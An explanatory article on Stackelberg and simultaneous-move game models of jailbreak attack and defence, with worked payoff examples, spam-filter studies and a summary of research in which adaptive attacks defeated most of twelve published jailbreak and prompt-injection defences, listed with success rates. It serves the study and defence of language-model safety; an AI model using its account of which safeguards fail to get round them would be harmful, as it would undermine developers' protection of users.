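# Stackelberg and simultaneous-move models of jailbreak attack and defence

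## The jailbreak game and what it means to move first

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a harmful answer despite this training. People search for jailbreaks by hand or with a program, often a second language model that writes candidate prompts. Developers respond with more training and with filters on the model's inputs and outputs. How well each side does depends on what the other does, and game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such choices.

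In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, numerical payoffs that measure how good each outcome is for each player, and rules about what each player knows when choosing. In a simultaneous-move game, neither player sees the other's choice before making its own. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy. The other, the follower, observes it and then chooses its own, and the leader cannot revise its strategy in response. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the model in 1934 for firms that compete on quantity, and security researchers later applied it to guards and intruders. Police at Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshals Service have both used scheduling programs based on it (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011, *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*).

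Researchers have modelled jailbreak attack and defence as both Stackelberg and simultaneous-move games, and they disagree about who moves first. They disagree partly about facts and partly about terminology.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

The defender is the protected model and its filters, or the developer who chooses them. The attacker is the person or program searching for jailbreaks. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture on inputs that fool machine-learning systems, Goodfellow (2018) asked researchers to specify what each side can do and what it is trying to minimise before claiming to study such a contest.

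In the simplest jailbreak game, the attacker sends one prompt and the model returns one reply. The defender's strategy is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of every possible reply to every possible prompt, usually written $\pi(r \mid q)$ for reply $r$ and prompt $q$. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine this policy. The attacker's strategy is a rule for producing prompts.

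The modeller has to judge what payoff each outcome should carry. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, use nearly the simplest payoffs possible, in which a jailbreak gives the attacker +1 and the defender −1, and every other outcome gives both of them 0. Under these payoffs, a model that refuses everything plays perfectly, because it loses nothing by refusing a harmless question. Most training schemes therefore penalise over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, give the attacker both harmful and harmless requests to disguise. The defender loses points for giving a harmful reply or refusing a harmless request, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

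The attacker's own expenses belong in the account too: hours of work, paid queries, banned accounts. Korzhyk and colleagues make the general point for physical security, where the cost of mounting an attack matters a good deal to the attacker and may hardly matter to the defender. A rough ledger for jailbreaks looks like this:

$$u_D = B - H, \qquad u_A = G - C$$

Here $B$ is the value of the help that ordinary users get, $H$ the harm done through jailbreaks, $G$ the attacker's gain from harmful answers and $C$ the cost of the search. The game is zero-sum if one side's gain is exactly the other's loss ($u_A = -u_D$), and general-sum otherwise. A fraudster who pays for his own queries and does not care whether the model helps ordinary users is playing a general-sum game. Some researchers still model it as zero-sum, either to be cautious or to simplify the mathematics.

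### What counts as a solution

A player may choose at random. A *mixed strategy* assigns a fixed probability to each available action; a *pure strategy* puts all the probability on one. Write $x$ for the defender's mixed strategy and $y$ for the attacker's, with

$$x_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i x_i = 1$$

and the same for $y$. Payoffs then become averages: $u_D(x,y) = \sum_i \sum_j x_i\, y_j\, u_D(i,j)$. A language model that samples its replies is in effect playing a mixed strategy for each prompt.

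A *best response* is a choice that gives a player the most, taking the other side's strategy as given. The attacker's best responses to $x$ form the set

$$BR(x) = \{\, y : u_A(x,y) \ge u_A(x,y') \text{ for all } y' \,\}$$

It is a set because several choices may tie for the top.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing alone:

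$$y^* \in BR(x^*) \quad\text{and}\quad u_D(x^*,y^*) \ge u_D(x,y^*) \text{ for all } x$$

This is the standard solution when both sides move at once.

A defender can also ignore its own payoff and simply make life as hard as possible for the attacker. That is a *minimax strategy*, one that makes the attacker's best achievable payoff as small as it can be:

$$x \in \arg\min_{x} \max_{y} u_A(x,y)$$

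The *strong Stackelberg equilibrium* is the standard solution when the defender commits first. The defender works out how the attacker would respond to each possible commitment and picks the one that turns out best for itself:

$$x^* \in \arg\max_{x} \; \max_{y \in BR(x)} u_D(x,y)$$

The second "max" assumes that if the attacker has several equally good responses, it chooses the one best for the defender. The word "strong" refers to this optimism, while the "weak" version breaks ties against the defender.

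The two models also assume different knowledge. A Stackelberg defender has to know the attacker's payoffs, while the attacker only needs to see the defender's strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, the attacker cannot see that strategy and has to infer it from the defender's payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues consider this assumption much harder to justify in practice.

### A game in which commitment pays

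Korzhyk and colleagues open with a small game in which the two solutions differ. One player picks a row and the other a column. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose both players move at once. If the column player picks c, the row player gets 1 from a and 0 from b. If the column player picks d, the row player gets 3 from a and 2 from b. Row a is better by 1 either way, so the row player picks a. The column player can work this out. Against a, it gets 1 from c and 0 from d, so it picks c. The only Nash equilibrium is (a, c), and the row player earns 1.

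Now suppose the row player commits first and the column player sees the commitment. Committing to a changes nothing. If the row player commits to b, the column player does better with d, which gives it 1, than with c, which gives it 0. The row player then gets 2. Conitzer (2016) works through the same game in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* and stresses that merely announcing b would fail. When the time came, the row player would gain 1 by switching to a, and the column player, foreseeing this, would play c.

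A mixture does better still. Let the row player commit to a with probability $p$ and b with probability $1-p$. The column player then expects

- from c: $p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p$
- from d: $p \cdot 0 + (1-p)\cdot 1 = 1-p$

and prefers d as long as $p < \tfrac12$. While it plays d, the row player earns $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$, which rises with $p$. So the row player wants $p$ as large as it can be without driving the column player over to c. At $p = 0.49$ it earns 2.49, at $p = 0.499$ it earns 2.499, and at exactly $p = \tfrac12$ the column player is indifferent, with 0.5 from either column. If the tie goes the row player's way, the column player picks d and the row player earns $\tfrac12 \cdot 3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 2.5$. That is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

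If the column player breaks the tie the other way, it picks c and the row player earns 0.5. Under that rule there is no best commitment, because any $p$ below one half can be improved on by a slightly larger one, but the row player's payoff drops to 0.5 when $p$ reaches one half. The optimistic rule is used to ensure that the problem has a solution. A leader that doesn't trust the follower to break ties in its favour can choose $p$ just below one half and earn almost as much.

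The row player is still not quite safe at $p = 0.49$. If the column player carelessly picks c, it loses only 0.02, but the row player's payoff falls from 2.49 to 0.49. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that mixed commitments are normally this fragile. If a finite game's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is either a pure strategy to which the follower has a single best response, or a mixed strategy that leaves the follower indifferent between responses, at least one of which is worse for the leader. Zero-sum games avoid this problem because any two responses that are equally good for the follower are also equally good for the leader.

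The table can be read as a game between a developer (the row player) and a would-be attacker (the column player). The developer can leave suspicious sessions alone (a) or investigate them afterwards (b), which lowers its payoff by 1. The attacker can attack (c) or stay away (d). An attack lowers the developer's payoff by 2 in either case, because the investigation comes too late to stop it. The attacker does better by attacking if the developer won't investigate and better by staying away if it will. A developer that decides session by session never investigates, because investigating only lowers its payoff, and so attackers attack. A developer that visibly commits to investigating half of all suspicious sessions keeps them away. The developer gains from commitment only through deterrence, which is possible only because the attacker's gain differs from the developer's loss.

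Conitzer warns that committing to a mixed strategy is different from drawing a pure strategy at random and then committing to the result. If the row player tosses a coin in public and is bound by the outcome, the column player answers a with c and b with d, and the row player averages 1.5 instead of 2.5. A developer that picks one of two filters at random and leaves it running for months is in a similar position against any attacker patient enough to find out which filter is in use. Choosing a filter at random for each message is closer to a real mixed strategy.

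### The order of policies and the order of messages

Who moves first depends on whether the game models the choice of policies or a single exchange. In the choice of policies, the defender moves first, because the developer trains a model, fixes its weights and releases it before attackers search for prompts that work against it. Within a single exchange, the attacker sends a prompt and the model replies, so the defender moves second.

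Both descriptions are true of the same chatbot. The developer fixes $\pi$ before the prompt $q$ arrives, and the reply is then drawn from $\pi(\cdot \mid q)$. The reply can therefore depend on the prompt, but nobody can revise $\pi$ between the prompt and the reply. Similarly, a chess program that always plays Black moves second in every game, but an opponent who owns a copy can study it beforehand and prepare a winning line.

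Game theorists make the corresponding distinction by what the follower sees. According to *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020), the follower in a Stackelberg game observes the leader's whole distribution over actions, whereas in a turn-based game like chess or poker it can react only to the action taken. Other work uses the term "Stackelberg" more loosely. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025), which applies the model to targeted phishing, says that a follower may in theory observe the mixed strategy, but defines best responses to a single observed action because it considers that case more common.

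Work on jailbreaks inherits the ambiguity. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, a method for training an attacker model and a defender model against each other, call the game sequential because the prompt comes before the reply. Their solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium: the defender must give a best reply to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends, and the attacker optimises with those replies in mind. In Stackelberg terms that makes the attacker the leader. Liu and colleagues let the attacker speak first in every round as well, yet they look for a Nash equilibrium between the two policies,

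$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\, r(q, r_D) \,]$$

where $r(q, r_D)$ scores the defender's reply $r_D$ to prompt $q$. There is no inconsistency in this. Messages alternate while neither policy counts as a response to the other. Han and Zhu, for their part, name the defender as leader twice over, once because it commits to a safety policy and once because, within each round of a conversation, the attacker reads its latest reply before writing the next prompt. These are separate claims, and the second would remain true of a model whose developer rewrote the policy every night.

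One could object that it doesn't matter which side commits to its policy first. If the defender gives the best possible reply to every prompt, an attacker who studies the policy finds nothing to exploit. Wen and colleagues prove, for example, that if every prompt has a safe fallback, such as a refusal, a defender in their equilibrium never gives an unsafe reply. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue similarly that if the reply to each prompt can be set separately, the best defender does not depend on the attacker.

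Real models fall short of that ideal for at least two reasons. First, one set of weights produces all the replies, so training that hardens a model against some prompts can shift its behaviour on others. Wen and colleagues concede that computing their exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models. Second, a prompt does not reveal who sent it. Paulus and colleagues write their ideal defender as a function of the prompt, the original request and the request's true class (harmful or harmless), but a deployed model gets only the prompt. The same question about a lethal dose may come from a nurse or a poisoner, and the best reply depends on how many of each are asking, which depends on what attackers have decided to do. Because models still have weaknesses to find and must guess at users' intentions, it matters a great deal which side can study the other.

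Goodfellow made this point about image classifiers in 2018. He argued that a defender who moves second can train on the attacks and usually wins, while a defender who moves first faces an extremely difficult problem, and he gave this as the main reason the field had not solved it. His example of an attacker moving first was the text CAPTCHA, the distorted lettering that websites used to keep out bots. The puzzle designers were trying to fool the network, and the network's builders could train on their puzzles. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains why the order matters. An attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and learn. If the procedure depends on the model's parameters, the distribution changes whenever the defender changes the model.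 Goodfellow also noticed that many papers don't specify who moves first, although those that give the attacker full access to the model implicitly put the defender first.

For a deployed language model, the order of messages is clear, but the order in which the developer and attacker choose their policies is open to dispute. Weights that stay fixed for weeks while strangers probe them look like a commitment. But developers also retrain models and change filters without notice, and most attackers see replies rather than the policy behind them, which brings the situation closer to simultaneous play. A developer therefore has to ask which order describes deployment and whether the answer changes which defender to build. It does in the two-by-two game, where the row player should always play a if its choice is hidden, but only half the time if its choice is seen. In other games, including all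 zero-sum games, a strategy that is optimal under one order is also optimal under the other, so a developer could leave the question of order open.

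## The case for treating the deployed model as the first mover

Those who favour the Stackelberg model start from the fact that a released chatbot's weights are fixed, so the model is the same on an attacker's hundredth attempt as on the first. They can also cite physical security and spam filtering, two older fields with the same structure, and experiments in which attackers adapted to language-model defences and then broke them.

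### Checkpoints and air marshals

Police at Los Angeles airport use a program called ARMOR to decide where to put checkpoints on the roads to the terminals and which terminals to patrol with bomb-sniffing dogs. The Federal Air Marshals Service uses a similar program, IRIS, to assign marshals to flights, which is a harder scheduling problem because each marshal has to fly a tour that returns to its starting point. Both programs randomise, so an attacker who watches for long enough can learn how often the dogs visit each terminal, but not where they will be tomorrow.

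Suppose a single dog team spends 60% of days at terminal A and 40% at terminal B. An attacker would gain 6 from an unguarded A, 3 from an unguarded B and nothing from a guarded terminal. He expects $0.4 \times 6 = 2.4$ from A and $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ from B, so he attacks A. He needs only his own payoffs and the two frequencies to make this choice. If he couldn't see the frequencies, he would also need the police's payoffs, and Korzhyk and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why the deployed systems use the Stackelberg model.

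People who write jailbreaks are in much the same position as an attacker who observes the defence before acting. Few of them know how a developer weighs the harm of refusing a nurse against the harm of helping a poisoner, but they don't need to, because they can send prompts and count how many the model refuses.

A second argument for the model is that a leader who can randomise does at least as well in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium as in any Nash equilibrium of the same game. Korzhyk and colleagues, who credit the point to von Stengel and Zamir, give a short proof. The leader can always commit to its strategy from the Nash equilibrium. The follower then plays a best response to that strategy and breaks ties in the leader's favour, so the leader gets at least its Nash payoff. The leader would choose a different commitment only if it were at least as good.

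The proof compares moving first with moving at the same time as the attacker. It shows that a defender who can't see the attack before choosing is not harmed by being observed, provided that the defender can randomise and knows what the attacker wants. This is consistent with Goodfellow's view that a defender who moves first is in serious trouble, because he was comparing moving first with moving second, after seeing the attack, which a defender would usually prefer. Some attackers will not bother to observe the defence, and for them full observation is too pessimistic an assumption.

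### A spam filter that anticipates the spammer

An email provider trains a filter on old messages and deploys it, and spammers then rewrite their templates until their messages get through. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models this as a game between a learner, who chooses the filter, and a "data generator", representing all senders of email, honest and dishonest.

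The learner chooses a list of weights $w$. The filter converts each email $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, gives it the score $f_w(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$ and blocks it if the score is positive. The generator sees $w$ and replaces each old email $x_i$ with a modified version $\dot{x}_i$. The learner's cost is

$$\theta_L(w,\dot{x}) = \sum_i c^L_i\, \ell_L(f_w(\dot{x}_i), y_i) + \frac{\rho_L}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

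Here $y_i$ records whether the email really is spam, $\ell_L$ penalises misclassification, $c^L_i$ is the importance of email $i$, and the last term discourages overcomplicated filters. The generator's cost is

$$\theta_G(w,\dot{x}) = \sum_i c^G_i\, \ell_G(f_w(\dot{x}_i), y_i) + \frac{\rho_G}{2n}\sum_i \lVert \phi(\dot{x}_i) - \phi(x_i)\rVert^2$$

The sender's cost function has two parts. The first penalises high spam scores, since senders want their mail delivered. The second penalises rewriting and grows with the square of the distance between the new email and the old one. The sender's and the filter's cost functions are not opposites, so the game is general-sum.

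The learner then solves

$$\min_w \max_{\dot{x}} \; \theta_L(w,\dot{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{x} \in \arg\min_{x'} \theta_G(w,x')$$

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation whose objective depends on the solution of an inner one. The "max" means that if several modifications suit the senders equally well, the learner prepares for the one that hurts it most. This is the weak, or pessimistic, tie-breaking rule rather than the strong one.

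Bilevel problems are hard in general, even when every function in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer get round the difficulty by assuming that $\ell_G$ is smooth and convex and that senders can reach any point in the space of $\phi$. The senders' best response is then unique in that space, so the tie-breaking rule drops out. If all emails count equally, it is

$$\phi(\dot{x}_i) = \phi(x_i) + \tau_i w, \qquad \tau_i = -\frac{1}{\rho_G}\,\ell_G'\big(f_w(x_i) + \tau_i \lVert w\rVert^2,\, y_i\big)$$

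Each email moves straight down the slope of the filter's score, and it moves further when rewriting is easier. The inner optimisation is now one equation per email, which a standard solver can handle together with the choice of $w$, although it may settle on a local optimum. Researchers are still improving the solvers. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026), for example, treats the case of a linear predictor with squared error.

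In the simplest version, the senders' loss is the score itself, so $\ell_G' = 1$ and every score falls by $\kappa = \lVert w\rVert^2/\rho_G$. A learner that anticipates this requires a margin of $1+\kappa$ from spam in the training data and only $1-\kappa$ from honest mail. The filter looks too strict on old email because it is trained for email that spammers have not yet written.

Brückner and Scheffer had earlier studied a simultaneous-move version, which they say a learner should rely on only if the senders are rational enough to play their part of the Nash equilibrium, the equilibrium is unique, and the senders know nothing about the filter when they write. A spammer with a test account violates the last condition. Brückner and Scheffer also reject the reverse order, in which the senders move first, because the learner would then see the new emails before training and would face only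 an ordinary fitting problem. Some 2026 work on language models nevertheless makes the attacker the leader. *Automatic Dialectic Jailbreak*, for example, does so in a contest between two models. This order assumes that the defender can study each attack strategy and respond before it does any harm.

Brückner and Scheffer tested the filters on four collections of email, the largest with 169,612 messages from 2007 to 2010. They trained each filter on samples of 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000, then tested it on all later messages in date order. They compared seven methods: two standard classifiers that ignore the adversary (a support vector machine and logistic regression), a support vector machine built to withstand changes in its inputs, the Nash version of logistic regression, and three Stackelberg filters with different losses for the senders. They divided each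 test set into 20 periods, giving 80 comparisons for each pair of methods, and counted how often one significantly beat the other.

The best Stackelberg filter, which used a logistic loss, beat ordinary logistic regression 57 times and lost 5 times. It beat a Stackelberg filter that treated the senders as purely hostile 48 times and lost 9 times. It beat the Nash filter 16 times and lost 14 times. The Nash filter beat ordinary logistic regression 72 times and never lost. Expecting an adversary helped a good deal, as did assuming that the adversary had aims of its own rather than pure hostility, but the order of moves made almost no difference. Most methods performed about equally well on the one collection that covered only a few months, presumably because spammers had little time to change.

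The experiment could hardly have shown that the order of moves had a large effect. All the emails came from archives, so no spammer had written any of them in response to the filters under test. The experiment measured how well each model of the spammer predicted how spam changed in general over several years.

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, keep the learner as leader but drop the assumptions that made the earlier problem easy. Their adversary chooses how often each word should appear and draws new emails from that distribution instead of editing old ones. Several choices may serve it equally well, and the learner again prepares for the worst of them. They derive equations that any optimum must satisfy and search numerically for a solution.

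They used two collections, one of 68,338 emails and one of about 3.2 million Amazon reviews, some of them fake. They trained on the earliest 2,000 items in each and tested on later years. On email up to 2001, their filter was generally no better than plain logistic regression and often worse. From 2003 on, it beat Brückner and Scheffer's filter every year for at least one setting of how much data the adversary may generate. On the reviews, it lost to Brückner and Scheffer's filter from 2004 to 2006 and beat it at every setting from 2012 to 2014. They tried seven settings, and a provider would have to choose one without knowing which would work best. The results also depended heavily on where the numerical search began. Still, the filter gives up some accuracy on today's data and does better once the adversary has had time to respond, which is what one would expect from a leader who prepares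 for a reply.

### What commitment buys on an ambiguous prompt

A small game puts a number on the value of commitment. Take again the question about a lethal dose, which reaches the model in the same words from nurses and poisoners. Answering all the harmless users is worth 1 in total. The would-be attackers have a mass of 0.5 on the same scale. Each of them gains 4 from an answer and pays 1 per try, and an answered attack costs the defender 10 per unit of mass. If the model refuses with probability $r$ and a share $a$ of the attackers try, the payoffs are

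$$u_A = 4(1-r) - 1 \quad \text{for each attacker who tries}$$

$$u_D = (1-r)(1 - 10 \times 0.5\,a) = (1-r)(1-5a)$$

Suppose first that both sides choose at once. If every attacker tries, each answer the model gives does more harm than good, so it should refuse everyone. But attackers would then lose 1 per try and stay away. With no attackers, the model should answer everyone, and the attackers would return. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed. If the model refuses a fraction $r$ of requests, attackers are indifferent between trying and staying away when $4(1-r) = 1$, so $r = 0.75$. If a fraction $a$ of attackers try, the defender is indifferent between answering and refusing when $5a = 1$, so $a = 0.2$. The defender earns 0, because harmless users get help worth 0.25 and attackers do 0.25 of damage.

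Now suppose the defender commits to refusing 76% of the time, and the attackers know it. An attacker's expected payoff from trying is $4 \times 0.24 - 1 = -0.04$, so nobody tries, and the defender earns 0.24. As the refusal rate falls towards 75%, its payoff approaches 0.25. Harmless users get almost exactly as much help as before, and the defender's whole gain comes from attackers no longer trying.

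Even with a public commitment, the developer can earn more than 0 only if the filter's verdict on this prompt is random. The developer earns 0 if the model always refuses and −4 if it always answers, because always answering attracts every attacker.

As in the two-by-two game, an announcement alone would fail, because once the attackers had left, the developer could raise its payoff from 0.24 to 1 by answering everyone. Weights that stay fixed after release make the commitment more credible than a promise to review each request on its merits.

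The defender can easily lose the benefit of moving first. If the attackers' true gain is 4.5 rather than 4, a model that refuses 76% of the time no longer deters them, because their expected gain of $4.5 \times 0.24 = 1.08$ exceeds the 1 they lose by trying. They all attack, and the defender gets $0.24 \times (-4) = -0.96$, well below its payoff in the Nash equilibrium. A cautious developer would set the refusal rate at 80%, which yields 0.20 and deters attackers whose gain is below 5. If each attempt reduces an attacker's payoff by $k$ instead of 1, the deterrent refusal rate is $1 - k/4$ and the defender gets about $k/4$. At $k = 0.04$, the model would have to refuse 99% of the time and the defender would get 0.01. Commitment therefore helps little when $k$ is small, and more if the developer can raise $k$, for instance by banning accounts.

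A developer can also commit to things other than a refusal rate. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, let the defender pay in advance for two capabilities, finding vulnerabilities before attackers do and repairing the system after a break-in. The attacker sees both and decides how hard to search. Write $m$ for the rate at which the defender finds a vulnerability and $\mu$ for the rate at which it repairs one that the attacker has begun to exploit. With search effort $e$, the attacker finds the vulnerability at rate $re$, where $r$ now stands for how productive the search is. It gains $v$ for each unit of time that the exploit works and pays $c$ per unit of effort:

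$$u_A = \frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{re}{re+m} - ce$$

The first unit of effort brings in $vr/(m\mu)$ and costs $c$. The attacker therefore stays away when

$$m\mu \ge \frac{vr}{c}$$

Suppose $v = 8$, $r = 1$ and $c = 2$, so the threshold is 4. A defender that finds and repairs vulnerabilities at rate 2 deters the attacker, as does one that finds them at rate 1 and repairs them at rate 4. If both rates are 1, the attacker searches and gets in first half the time.

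The defender may prefer not to deter every attack. With the repair rate held fixed, Majumdar and Chavan show that full deterrence is worthwhile only if each extra unit of discovery costs at most $Lc/(2vr)$, where $L$ is the defender's loss per unit of time under attack. If discovery costs somewhat more, the defender does best to buy some protection and tolerate some attacks. If it costs much more, the defender does best to buy none. These results assume that the defender knows $v$, $r$ and $c$, but nobody has published reliable figures for the people who attack chatbots.

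### What happened when attackers adapted

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on language models. Researchers commonly test a proposed defence against a fixed list of known attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program not adapted to it. Such a test measures the defender's payoff against one attacker strategy chosen in advance, but a Stackelberg defender needs to know its payoff against the attacker's best response. Nasr and colleagues tried to get closer to the second payoff for 12 published defences by tuning an attack to each one, with generous computing power.

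Most of the 12 defences had reported attack success rates near zero. After attackers adapted to the defences, the rate was above 90% for most of them. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Marks trusted text; repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
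| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 96 to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Screens text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
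| Data Sentinel | Gives the model a hidden test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

The contrast with fixed attacks is clearest where both figures come from the same benchmark. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of that benchmark's standard attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. More than 500 human attackers entered an online competition. On a subset of the tests, they collectively succeeded every time, while one of the automated methods succeeded 69% of the time.

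An automated attacker succeeded against the MELON defence 76% of the time with no information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. An attacker who sees little more than the outcomes of its attempts can therefore already do much of what a follower does in the Stackelberg model.

Data Sentinel shows that training with the right game in mind does not guarantee robustness. Its designers trained the detector with a minimax objective so that it would withstand adaptive attackers, but Nasr and colleagues evaded it in every case. A leader can prepare only for the replies it can imagine or compute, and the attackers in training may be much weaker than later ones. Nasr and colleagues draw a similar lesson from image classifiers, where training against a fixed set of attacks failed and only training that generated new attacks along the way gave meaningful robustness.

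These experiments support one part of the Stackelberg case very well: a defence that looks strong against attacks chosen in advance may be weak against a best response. They provide less evidence about deterrence, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately left aside how hard each defence was to break, while in the nurse-and-poisoner game the effort each attempt takes determines whether anyone attacks at all. Nasr and colleagues also warn that the figures cannot be compared across defences, because the benchmarks differ. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers are aimed mainly at jailbreaks, although the other results support the same conclusion.

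Later work has mostly accepted the criticism. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which breaks a published jailbreak defence and rebuilds it, calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims. It also cites an attack by Schwinn and Geisler that succeeded every time against both released Circuit Breakers models. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined defences, reports results only from attackers who know the defence they face, and identifies the one defence it lacked the budget to test this way.

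Some defences remain partly effective under such tests. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) let attackers refine their attacks against the finished version of SkillSonar, a guard for AI agents that load packaged skills. The guard lowered the attack success rate in all six risk categories, from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on privacy and data flow, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% in the hardest category. The attackers had three rounds of refinement, far fewer than Nasr and colleagues would ask for, so success rates may be higher under a more determined attack.

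Another reply is to keep updating the defence after release. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) proposes this because an attacker learns from every failed attempt, while a fixed defence learns nothing from the attacks it blocks. *DARWIN* (2026) trains an attacker and a guard model against each other in stages. Its guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine benchmarks, compared with 89.6% for a guard trained once on a fixed set of attacks. But when an attacker from a later stage faced a guard from an earlier one, it succeeded up to 84% of the time. A developer that updates its guard regularly is therefore still the first mover between updates, and that interval is long enough for an attack.

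A developer that publishes a model's weights can't update the copies others have already downloaded. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), a defence against people who edit a model's weights to remove its refusals, therefore treats the problem as a Stackelberg game. The defender commits to a modified set of weights, then the attacker inspects them and chooses the best attack. The attacker's payoff falls with the resources the attack takes and with any damage to the model's usefulness beyond a set limit. This game closely matches what happens when anyone can download the model.

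## The case for a simultaneous zero-sum game

Most attackers can't see a chatbot's policy, which may also change without notice, so each side has to plan for what it expects the other to do. If each side's gain is also the other's loss, the defender can prepare for the worst attackers could do without knowing what they want.

### Spam filters that nobody publishes

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, argue for modelling spam filtering with simultaneous moves. The Stackelberg model assumes that senders know the whole filter. Brückner et al. call this "usually a pessimistic approximation of reality", because neither email providers nor credit card companies publish full details of their security measures. They prefer a repeated simultaneous game if the email provider can add each new wave of spam to its training data and update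 the filter.

The simultaneous game of Brückner and colleagues has the same kind of cost functions as Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg version, but neither side sees the other's choice, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium. The two sides' costs still need not be opposite, and when they are not, Brückner and colleagues consider minimax filters too pessimistic. Their work therefore supports simultaneous moves but not the zero-sum assumption.

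Players who can't see each other need a single equilibrium to aim for. If there are two, the learner may prepare for one while the senders play the other, and both may do arbitrarily badly. At least one equilibrium exists if the loss functions are smooth and convex, the penalties on complicated filters and on rewriting are strongly convex, and each side chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set. Brückner and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique under three further conditions:

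- The two sides' loss functions have the same curvature (second derivative) at every filter score.
- The penalties on complicated filters and on rewriting are, taken together, large enough.
- Either both sides give each email the same importance, or the marginal cost of rewriting one email doesn't depend on how senders rewrite the others.

They describe the first condition as a crucial restriction, but the logistic loss meets it. If a spam email gets score $z$, the learner's loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$ and the senders' is $\log(1+e^{z})$. One falls as the other rises, yet both have the second derivative $e^z/(1+e^z)^2$. For logistic regression the second condition becomes

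$$\rho_L\,\rho_G \ge n\sum_i c^L_i\,c^G_i$$

which reduces to $\rho_L\,\rho_G \ge 1$ when all $n$ emails count equally. If rewriting is expensive for senders, with $\rho_G = 8$, the learner's penalty $\rho_L$ can be as low as 1/8. If rewriting is cheap, with $\rho_G = 1/2$, it must be at least 2. A provider whose old mail is a poor guide to future mail therefore has to keep its filter simple. In tests from random starting points, two different solving methods always reached the same equilibrium when the condition held, and still did so when the product fell short by a factor of up to 4. With larger shortfalls some runs failed to converge or headed for different equilibria.

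To measure how the precaution affects performance, Brückner and colleagues first simulated senders who rewrite their mail exactly as the equilibrium predicts. They scored filters by F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked mail that is spam, and equals 1 for a perfect filter. On one provider's mail, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.957 and the Nash version 0.924 when senders changed nothing. When senders rewrote their mail, logistic regression scored 0.912 and the Nash version 0.925. The Nash version therefore scored 0.033 lower without rewriting and 0.013 higher with it. On mail from public mailing lists, it scored only 0.003 lower without rewriting and 0.018 higher with it.

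The filters were also tested on real mail received later, with 80 comparisons for each pair of methods. The Nash support vector machine significantly beat the ordinary one 65 times and lost twice, and Nash logistic regression beat the ordinary version 59 times and lost 5 times. Both Nash filters also beat a minimax filter, which assumes that senders will delete from each spam email the 25 words whose removal hurts the filter most. Each won 57 times against it, while the Nash support vector machine lost 5 times and Nash logistic regression lost 3 times.

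That last result counts against treating senders as purely hostile, but some of the Nash filters' advantage may come from being designed for senders who add words as well as delete them. The minimax filter is designed only for deletion. As in the Stackelberg tests on archived mail, no spammer in the experiment was responding to the filters.

The simultaneous model also requires each side to know the other's costs, which can be hard to learn. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate $\rho_G$, the senders' cost of rewriting, from the most recent training mail, but found that it barely affected performance on that mail. They fixed it at 8 for one filter and 2 for the other.

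### Why make the payoffs opposite

The uniqueness proof doesn't apply to language models, because a network's loss is not convex in its weights. A jailbreak game may therefore have several equilibria. This is a serious problem in a general-sum game, but in a zero-sum game all equilibria have the same value, and a defender strategy from one is optimal against an attacker strategy from another. By the minimax theorem, the order of commitment also doesn't matter in a finite zero-sum game, provided both sides can randomise.

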